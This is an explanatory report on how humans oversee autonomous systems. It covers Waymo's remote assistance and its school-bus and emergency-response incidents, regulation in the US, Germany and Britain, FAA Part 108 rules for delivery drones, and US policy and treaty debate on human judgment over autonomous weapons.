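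Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. It is also unclear how many of the later incidents began with a wrong answer from a person, which a software update might not prevent.

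### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies mainly for refusing to say how often people intervene. Markey argued that cars that frequently need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should know. May Mobility answered that companies measure this differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo said that its cars were making fewer requests per mile, that a raw count is not very informative because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and that the figures are trade secrets.

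Waymo's objection to the raw count is reasonable, but Markey had also asked how often human input changes the car's plan, and that figure would exclude requests that cars resolve alone. Motional came closest to answering. The share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. This shows that its cars have become better at handling obstacles relative to other problems, but not how often they need help, because the total number of interactions could have stayed the same or risen.

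Waymo's published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often its workers help its cars. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 workers were busy around the clock, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or up to 3.5 for each of the roughly 400,000 weekly rides. The true figure must be lower, since no workforce is busy all the time, but the public can't tell whether people help on most rides or hardly any.

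Markey also criticised Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies employs remote workers abroad. Waymo replied that it trains the Philippine workers in the road rules of the places where its cars drive and leaves the most complex cases to its American team. The worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so neither working abroad nor holding a foreign licence explains that mistake, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the overseas workers make more mistakes or fewer.

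On latency, Markey's office published the following figures. A dash means that it gave none.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

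Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has found a similar threshold for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines probably matters little when a worker takes seconds to answer and the car checks the advice. The missing delay figure from Tesla is more worrying, because its remote workers can drive the cars.

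All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. His office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The claim is more convincing when the advice is a suggested path, which a car can check against what its sensors detect, than when it is the answer to a factual question, as in Austin.

The companies also treat their remote staff differently. Remote workers at Aurora have 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break every 75 minutes. When a Waymo worker makes a mistake, the company immediately takes them off live requests and retrains them. Waymo measures its workers on accuracy and speed, which could encourage them to answer quickly when it would be better to look more closely.

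### Decisions for a whole fleet

Remote workers deal with one car at a time. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides when to restrict driving or issue an urgent software change, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA show how quickly people acted on four problems. One of these, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), involved a car that detected deep flood water and drove on at reduced speed.

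| Problem | First reported event | What people decided | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Change the software | 5–17 November |
| Missing ramp closure signs in Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Restrict freeway driving | After meetings that began on 20 April |
| Driving towards flood water | 20 April 2026 | Avoid fast roads when and where flooding is likely | The same day |
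| Driving between cones in the Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Restrict freeway driving | After a meeting on 19 May |

People can restrict a fleet much faster than they can repair its software. Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain within hours to address the flood problem, by changing its weather controls and maps, and then worked on a permanent solution. It chose to address the school bus problem by changing the software, and eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update.

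Austin's school district had listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually travel to and from school. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo can't have been following such a restriction on Monday 12 January, when its car met the school bus just before 8 a.m. Pausing for a few hours a day would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected children from both software faults and human mistakes.

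The company also has to decide when to lift a restriction. After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better and prioritise them over other freeway hazards. It began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026. On 17 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it off them again because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo attributed the stoppage to new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then suspended freeway rides in every city, Weaver reported the next day in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026). Waymo evidently lifted its restriction too early, and a regulator had to reimpose it in California.

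In the school bus and freeway cases, Waymo's software gave too much priority to one reasonable goal over another. Engineers can't fix this just by making the cars more cautious, since a car that stops whenever it is unsure will block more roads. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, the fleet's general level of caution works well in ordinary traffic. But the average is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations such as floods and closed freeways, where people have had to step in.

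### When stopping makes things worse

A car's usual fallbacks are stopping and pulling over, and either can do harm. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, as it might after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, according to techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023).

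Clearing the lane usually protects everyone, but in this case the car should have stayed still. The software needed the pedestrian's location, and no rule about the safest place to stop could substitute for it.

In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between stationary cars. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how the car stopped in its lane and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. A remote worker can check that nobody is under a car before it moves, if the cameras show enough. However, Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even without a remote worker's confirmation, so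 in some cases the decision to move will depend entirely on the software.

Stopping can also endanger people far from the car. On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in central Austin. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby stopped sideways across the street while trying to make a U-turn, blocking an ambulance that then had to find another route.

A police officer eventually moved the car. He scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed almost another minute to switch off the driving system and take the wheel, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, and officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it hadn't significantly hindered the response.

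A few minutes later, firefighters were clearing a route for ambulances when four or five more Waymo cars held them up at a junction. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars through, a fire battalion chief said in The Austin Chronicle. Waving a human driver through takes seconds. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff.

This shows a weakness in relying on the car to request human input. The people who most needed the cars to move were standing in front of them but had no direct way to change what the cars were doing. A firefighter's hand signal is a new constraint from someone with the authority to set it, but it is useless if the car can't interpret it or doesn't give it priority.

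Similar problems have occurred elsewhere. In July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). In November, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). That car needed to stay back, while the cars in Austin needed to move, so neither "stop when unsure" nor "keep going" would work as a general rule.

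### How Aurora divides the work on its trucks

A truck stopped on a freeway is a serious hazard, because other vehicles approach it at high speed and it takes up a lot of road. Aurora therefore requires that a truck remain safe even if no remote worker answers its request. In that case, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This would make it a "strong" system by Zilberstein's definition, as long as there is somewhere safe to pull off.

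Aurora's remote workers, in Texas and Pennsylvania, can advise a truck about situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck acts on the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. Nobody can steer, brake or accelerate it remotely, so a hacker who broke into the remote assistance system couldn't drive it. But a truck stuck in a bad place may have to wait for someone to reach it in person.

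For trucks, much of the important human judgement comes before the trip starts. Dispatchers must judge how much a late delivery matters, since advice about a closed road doesn't settle that. When a storm is coming, a dispatcher can delay a departure at little risk, while a remote worker who gets a request from a truck already in the storm has fewer and worse options.

### Legal duties in the United States, Germany and Britain

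The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as Markey's office points out. NHTSA can investigate defects and require companies to report crashes, but it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. It can set conditions in advance when a company needs an exemption from vehicle rules. Zoox operates under an exemption that allows remote assistance and requires training and reporting.

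States have gone further, particularly on emergencies. California requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. One caller during the San Francisco power cut had waited 53 minutes. Officials can also electronically order an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. Companies that ignore such an order risk losing their permits, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set standards for remote staff and allow driverless trucks in the state.

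An electronic order would work well on a night like the one in Austin, because one message reaches every car and nobody has to interpret a hand signal. But it can't free a car that is already stuck, and someone has to remember to send it during an emergency. Texas tightened its own rules in 2026, and companies there will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

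Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless car to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The car may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved. If it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger road safety, and even then the car must not carry it out if it would put people at risk.

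German law therefore requires the supervisor to approve an action, whereas the remote worker in Austin only had to answer a factual question. This difference may matter, because someone who has to approve driving past a stopped bus is more likely to think about children in the road than someone who has to say whether its signals are on. The German procedure wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake, since a car relying on wrong information may never detect that it is about to break a rule.

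Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a vehicle drives, and requires the vehicle to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. This duty includes problems the car doesn't report, such as when it blocks an ambulance, so a British operator may need to watch its fleet more actively than Waymo's remote workers do.

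The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold important safety information from the authorities. A regulator could use its powers to obtain the intervention figures that Markey couldn't get, even if the public never saw them. Most of this has not been tested on a large scale. In 2025 the British government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

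## Delivery and inspection drones

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance to cars, but it is preparing rules for drones that fly *beyond visual line of sight*, too far away for their operators to see. Most commercial drones must stay in view unless the company has a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Amazon's delivery drones fly under an exemption. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, proposed general rules called Part 108.

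The rules are not yet in force. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to finish them, but the agency missed the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version had been under White House review since 10 July and may differ from the proposal described here.

### One flight from approval to landing

Under the FAA's proposal, a company that uses a drone to carry blood from a hospital to a clinic 12 kilometres away would need the agency's approval for the area long before the flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the company would have to give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the places for take-off, landing and loading. It would also have to ensure radio coverage and have a procedure to follow if it loses contact with the drone.

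When the clinic orders the blood, staff check for airspace restrictions and hazards along the way. Software plots a route no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres) and compares it with other drones' routes, so that no two drones are scheduled to be in the same place at the same time. The drone takes off from a site closed to the public and flies itself, and the person watching it usually has nothing to do.

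Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second and can stay up for 20 minutes, of which the company keeps the last four in reserve. The trip takes eight minutes in still air. If the wind rises to a headwind of 10 metres per second, it takes 13 minutes, and at 13 metres per second it takes nearly 17, which cuts into the reserve. Software can work this out and turn the drone round, but whether it should do so depends on what the blood is for.

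The drone should turn back if the clinic is only restocking its fridge, but perhaps not if a patient is bleeding. Suppose sending a van instead would raise the patient's risk of dying by 2 percentage points. There is a 5% chance that the wind will bring the drone down on the way, in which case the van sets out late and the risk rises by another percentage point. One such crash in a thousand kills someone on the ground.

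> Benefit to the patient: 0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 1% = 1.85%
>
> Risk to people below: 0.05 × 0.1% = 0.005%

With these invented figures, the patient gains 370 times as much as the people below lose. An ordinary parcel brings no such benefit, and a company that made 1,000 flights a day at this risk would kill someone about every 20 days. Software can do this calculation, but only if the clinic has given it information about the patient. Someone must also have the authority to impose a risk on strangers who gain nothing from the flight. The manufacturer's operating limits are a constraint, so the drone should stay on the ground if the wind exceeds them, however urgent the delivery.

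| Decision | Time available | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to launch in worsening weather | Minutes or hours | The drone stays on the ground or follows a preset weather limit |
| Whether a medical load justifies more risk | Minutes | The software treats it like any other parcel |
| Whether to clear an area for a rescue helicopter | Minutes if someone calls ahead, otherwise seconds | The drone avoids only aircraft that it can detect |
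| Where to land in trouble | Seconds to a few minutes | The drone uses a site or rule chosen beforehand |

### The supervisor and the coordinator

Part 108 would divide these decisions between two jobs, neither of which would require a pilot's licence. The *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including training and compliance with each aircraft's limits. The *flight coordinator* would oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. On the blood flight, the supervisor might decide in advance which deliveries may use the reserve, and the coordinator would judge whether this one qualifies.

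Under the FAA's proposal, the coordinator couldn't fly the drone by hand. The FAA's explanation, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), rules out joysticks and allows buttons or touchscreens only for simple commands, such as a new speed, altitude or heading. This should prevent steering mistakes like those that put remotely driven Teslas into a fence and a barricade. A coordinator could still order a drone down to the height of a mast, so the drone needs to check commands against its map and sensors.

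Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the same drone model in the previous 12 months. Five uneventful hours would give them very little practice, so Bainbridge's warning about operators who practise only in emergencies seems to apply. Manual skills matter less when there is no joystick, but coordinators still need practice in judging storms.

According to DroneXL, a coordinator is required only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If the FAA accepted instructions that didn't, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. The supervisor would still be responsible for the flight, but might learn of a problem only afterwards.

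The proposal moves responsibility from the individual pilot to the company, which CSIS considers a better match for how corporate drone programmes work. A company controls the software, staffing and training, so it can fix causes of accidents that no single pilot can. The disadvantage is that a coordinator who refuses to launch in bad weather may be able to cite only the procedures of a company that earns money from flights, whereas a licensed pilot can cite a personal legal duty.

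### How many drones per coordinator

The proposed rule sets no numerical limit on how many drones one person may supervise. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) paraphrases section 108.210(b) as barring coordinators from managing more drones than they can safely handle in both normal and emergency conditions. DroneXL reports that the manufacturer would determine whether one person may supervise several drones, and the FAA says it would evaluate proposals for such supervision case by case.

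The proposed Part 108 would limit how many drones a company could have with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval. The limit would be 100 delivery drones or 25 survey drones, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A larger fleet would need a certificate and closer oversight. These limits don't determine how many people must watch the drones, so Part 108 wouldn't set a national ratio of drones to coordinators.

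The words "and emergency" could matter more than any of these caps. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, a coordinator who is busy no more than 70% of the time can look after 14 drones. But if a thunderstorm forces every drone to find a new landing place within four minutes, and the coordinator needs 30 seconds to choose each one, the coordinator can manage only eight.

A company could meet the emergency standard by assigning eight drones to each coordinator or by making emergencies easier to handle. If the software has already picked a safe landing place for every drone, the coordinator can land them all with one command. The number of drones one coordinator can handle then depends mainly on how good those landing places are, and the FAA would have to assess them before approving a high ratio.

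### Giving way to a rescue helicopter

A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying towards it at 25 will close a gap of 1.5 kilometres in 20 seconds. If the coordinator takes ten seconds to notice and understand the problem, only ten remain. The drone therefore has to give way by itself. Under the proposal, it would yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, usually through a system called ADS-B.

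Helicopters that don't broadcast their position are the difficult case. Drones currently give way to all crewed aircraft, but under the proposal, crewed aircraft that aren't broadcasting would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, for the busier classes of controlled airspace, and for the most densely populated areas. According to CSIS, drones wouldn't need to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft outside those classes of airspace and densely populated areas.

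A helicopter landing beside a crash on a country road could fall outside all these exceptions. Its pilot would then have to spot and avoid a small drone that might not react. Such cases may not be rare, because DroneXL reports that most police and government aircraft don't broadcast their positions, even at low altitude.

If the emergency services call ahead, the coordinator can reduce the danger by closing the area around the accident to all the company's drones. This adds a constraint without anyone having to track the helicopter. It only works if somebody at the company answers quickly, which Waymo failed to do during the San Francisco power cut.

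AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. Some drone manufacturers consider even the FAA's limited requirement unrealistic and would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry broadcasting equipment. The FAA also leans towards electronics, and its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls for moving on from avoiding collisions by "looking out of plexiglass windows". However, the agency reopened public comments on the question in January 2026.

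CSIS objects that the proposal mixes two separate risks. Population density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone could hurt, but not to how likely the drone is to meet a helicopter, because some aircraft often fly low over sparsely populated land. This objection seems right, and it applies directly to the country road.

Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947, most drone flights beyond the remote pilot's sight need an authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The usual method, SORA, scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger of a collision in the air separately, and uses both scores to set the safety requirements. The company must also name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, specify who or what takes on the pilot's duties. The EU approach can fit requirements more closely to a particular place,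 but each new operation takes more work.

### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the NTSB's factual report on the first drone, which covers the hours before the collision. The site also has the flight data for the second drone.

| Time | Event |
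|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58:04 | It begins to drop, from about 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds |

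The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet, but the operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. The sky was clear and the wind calm. Neither drone's sensors prevented the collision, and the NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause.

Amazon's crews normally scanned the rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The route was clear at 6:58 but blocked about an hour later, roughly four hours before the next scan. The plan now contained an outdated fact that the software had no way to detect, although nobody's priorities had changed.

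Once the first drone had departed, a person probably could not have corrected the plan in time, because the flight lasted only 99 seconds and nobody was expecting a crane. There was plenty of time before departure, since the crane had been up for at least an hour and 47 minutes. Anyone who knew about it could have sent the drone higher or by another route. When the crew did its scan, the crane had been on site for almost an hour and a half but was still folded, so a crew looking only for tall objects would have missed it. A crew that also looked for folded cranes could have asked the workers what they planned to do.

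The second collision was much easier to prevent. The second drone was still on the ground for more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, although police described the two as flying "back to back", according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). It would have stayed there under a rule that when a drone disappears in flight, nobody launches another on the same route until someone has found out why. The rule would have worked even if nobody knew about the crane.

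Software could apply that rule automatically, though some parcels would arrive late. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what Amazon's staff saw during those seven minutes, so it is unclear whether the problem was the display, the procedure or a person's attention.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The review found no fault in the system, and Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions (Particle.news, *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*). The drones may well have worked as designed, but the design relied on rooftop data that could be five hours old. Hourly scans would have found this crane before the first flight.

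### When the link is lost

A coordinator can correct a plan in flight only while the drone can receive commands. If the link fails, the drone has to rely on decisions that people made before take-off. The details vary by model, but a typical sequence goes like this:

1. The drone and the control station exchange short messages at regular intervals. When one doesn't arrive, the drone starts a timer.
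2. The drone carries on for a few seconds, since most gaps are brief, and tries a backup link if it has one.
3. When the timer reaches its limit, the drone switches to its lost-link plan. The coordinator sees its last known position and can warn others or hold back further launches.
4. The drone returns home, hovers or lands, depending on the plan.
5. If the link comes back, the coordinator can choose again. If the battery falls to a set level first, the drone lands wherever the plan allows.

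A drone that returns home lands at a prepared site, away from the public. But it has to fly over people again on the way, and nobody can steer it away from a helicopter that it can't detect. There may also be new obstacles along the route. A drone that launched from Tolleson before the crane went up could have encountered it on the way back.

A failure of the mobile network could send a whole fleet home at once. Suppose 30 drones reach the same landing pad together, each with a four-minute battery reserve, and each takes 30 seconds to land. Only eight would land before the reserve ran out. The queue would resemble Waymo's backlog during the power cut, except that the drones would be using up their batteries while they waited. Spreading them over several landing sites would help if the company had arranged it beforehand.

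Hovering gives the link time to recover and keeps the drone where staff expect it to be. It suits a short interruption over empty ground. Over a street, the people below are exposed for as long as the drone hovers. A hovering drone can also block airspace that a rescue helicopter needs, and if it stays too long, it may not have enough charge left to reach a safe landing place.

A drone clears the airspace fastest by landing immediately, which takes 20 seconds from a height of 60 metres at 3 metres per second. However, this shifts the danger to whatever is below, which might be a child, a busy road or a cable too thin for the drone's sensors to detect. Amazon tests its drones with simulated failures, including blocked landing zones and fog, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

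Flying near houses is hazardous even when the drone keeps its control link. In November 2026 an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, as Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

The best response to a lost link depends on where the drone is, so a single rule should not cover the whole flight. The blood drone might return home during the first half of its route, continue to the clinic during the second, and land early only at fields that somebody has checked. The company would have to review those choices whenever the area changed. Under Part 108 it would also have to report lost links and unplanned landings to the FAA, and those reports would help show which choices work.

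Inspection drones need a different plan for losing their link. Part 108 would not require them to detect and avoid other aircraft when they fly, with the owner's permission, within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges or pipelines, because no crewed aircraft should be that close. If a drone loses its link beside a power line and climbs to fly straight home, it enters airspace where it could meet other aircraft while nobody can direct it. Landing immediately could put it on the tracks or under live cables. Flying back along the line keeps it away from other aircraft, but its battery must be large enough for the longer route.

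## Armed drones

An armed drone that loses its control link may carry on and attack the target its pilot has chosen, whereas a delivery drone can return home, hover or land. How much control people keep over the attack depends on which decisions they made before the link failed.

### Five decisions in an attack

Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from reaching an enemy position, and a pilot has a small drone that carries explosives.

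| Decision | Example | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Military aim (objective) | Stop supplies reaching the position | Commander |
| Permitted kinds of target (constraint) | Military lorries outside the village | Commander, with legal advice |
| Particular target (strategy) | The second lorry on the north road | Pilot |
| Timing (strategy) | Before the lorry reaches the village | Pilot, until the link fails |
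| Final approach (execution) | Keep the lorry in view and steer into it | Onboard software |

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, and drones often lose their link to the pilot in the last part of the flight. Some Ukrainian drones therefore carry *terminal guidance* software, which steers the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it even if the video and controls cut out.

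The pilot has delegated only the steering, but can no longer call off the attack once the link is lost. This matters more the longer the drone flies alone. Suppose civilians come near the target about once every ten minutes. If the software is in charge for ten seconds, the chance that some arrive is under 2%, but for a weapon that circles for 20 minutes looking for something to attack, the chance is 86%. Such a weapon also picks the specific target, so people decide only the goal, the permitted kinds of target and the area.

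### Why a target can change after launch

A bus may pull up beside the lorry. The lorry is still a military target, but destroying it would now harm far more civilians. The crew may also climb out with their hands up, and the law of war forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by signalling to the camera, which worked because a pilot was watching.

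Sometimes people learn that their information was wrong even though nothing at the scene has changed. A lorry that belonged to the army last week may now belong to an aid organisation. Attacking a lawful target can also become pointless, for example if another drone has already blocked the road or a ceasefire has begun.

Onboard software could plausibly detect a bus. Surrender is harder to recognise, since a raised arm can mean several things. The drone's cameras cannot detect a ceasefire or a correction to an intelligence file. These cases meet two of the conditions for sending a decision to a person, because the relevant information lies outside the system's inputs and a mistake is irreversible. But the drone cannot send the decision to anyone when the link is down, so people have to compensate beforehand by keeping the unsupervised flight short and choosing places where civilians are unlikely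 to appear.

The drone can also be programmed to break off an attack when its confidence is low. This is usually safer than attacking, but the drone still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere.

### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of the law of war govern most of these judgments. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only soldiers and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander expects. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including cancelling an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is harder to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall.

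Distinction depends partly on recognising objects, which software can do well. But the status of many objects depends on how they are used. A school is civilian but can lose its protection if soldiers fire from it. A commander therefore has to judge what people are doing in a building as well as what kind of building it is.

Proportionality looks at first like the weighted sums that route planners use. If A is the military advantage, H the expected harm to civilians and w a fixed weight, the rule might be:

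> attack only if A > w × H

Suppose w is 10 and the attack would probably kill two civilians, so A has to exceed 20. An enemy gun shelling a crowded town might score 100, while the same gun might score 5 if it had no ammunition left. The two cases look identical to the drone, because the advantage depends on the rest of the battle and on what the commander is trying to achieve.

The commander could enter A by hand before launch, as a dispatcher can enter the value of a load. That would help, but A could be out of date within minutes. The weight is also harder to justify than a dispatcher's. A company may decide for itself what a lost load costs, whereas the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. Reasonable commanders can disagree about what is excessive, and someone has to be accountable for the judgment in each case.

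The formula also applies to only one attack at a time. If the lorry will leave the village in ten minutes, waiting may bring the same advantage and harm nobody. The commander should then wait, even if an immediate attack passes the test.

Numbers are more useful as limits. Armed forces have set ceilings on expected civilian deaths, above which a more senior officer must approve a strike. Software can enforce such a ceiling by blocking any attack expected to exceed it. However, an attack below the ceiling can still be disproportionate, since even one civilian death would be excessive if the target had no military value.

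### US policy on human judgment

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A person doesn't have to steer it or approve each shot. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that find and attack targets by themselves.

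The drone in the lorry example would count as *semi-autonomous*. The 2024 edition of the *Defense Primer* explains that semi-autonomous weapons, which include "fire and forget" missiles, engage only targets that a human operator has selected. They don't need the special approval that senior officials must give to most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before use.

The exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. If the software is designed to lock on to the next similar vehicle when the lorry disappears behind trees, it is choosing a target, and the drone seems to belong in the stricter category.

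The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get more input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get more input, so it must stop unless it can still reach its target within those limits. The rule also gives little protection if a bus arrives and the software can't recognise it.

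Critics have objected to the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 revision again did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguities. One reason to keep the standard flexible is that a gun that shoots down incoming missiles allows much less time for judgment than a drone following a lorry. However, a standard this loose is difficult to enforce because it is difficult to violate.

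The 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The phrase about human judgment could well survive an update. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon kept it unchanged in the previous revision and that it has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

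Congress has some oversight. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A Senate committee has also approved a bill with rules for autonomous weapons, but its passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

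### Whether a treaty should require human control

Supporters of a binding treaty, including Human Rights Watch, argue that complying with the law of war requires human judgment. A treaty would also be harder to change than a national policy, which a president can order officials to rewrite in 90 days. A flaw in software can affect every weapon that runs it, while one soldier's bad judgment usually affects fewer attacks.

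The first military argument for delegation is that, if only remotely controlled weapons were allowed, an enemy could defeat them with a jammer. The Congressional Research Service reports a belief that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or absent and existing systems might fail. A drone that loses contact with its pilot and crashes at random may also endanger civilians more than one that continues to its target.

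Time pressure is the other main argument. If 30 missiles approach a ship at once, a crew that had to approve each shot would probably be too slow. The 2023 directive exempts some defences against such attacks from senior review if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets.

Jamming in the last few seconds of a flight is a good reason to let software finish an approach to a target that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let software choose the target. An army that faces jamming throughout a flight and wants to hit moving vehicles may still see no alternative to letting software choose. Enemy interference can also make the software fail. The 2012 version of the directive listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

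A treaty could require a person to select each target, limit how long and how far a weapon may fly unsupervised, and make an exception for defence against missiles. It would permit the Ukrainian form of terminal guidance but not a drone that searches for people to attack. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because the two kinds of drone might differ only in their software.

After 13 years of discussion, the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text.

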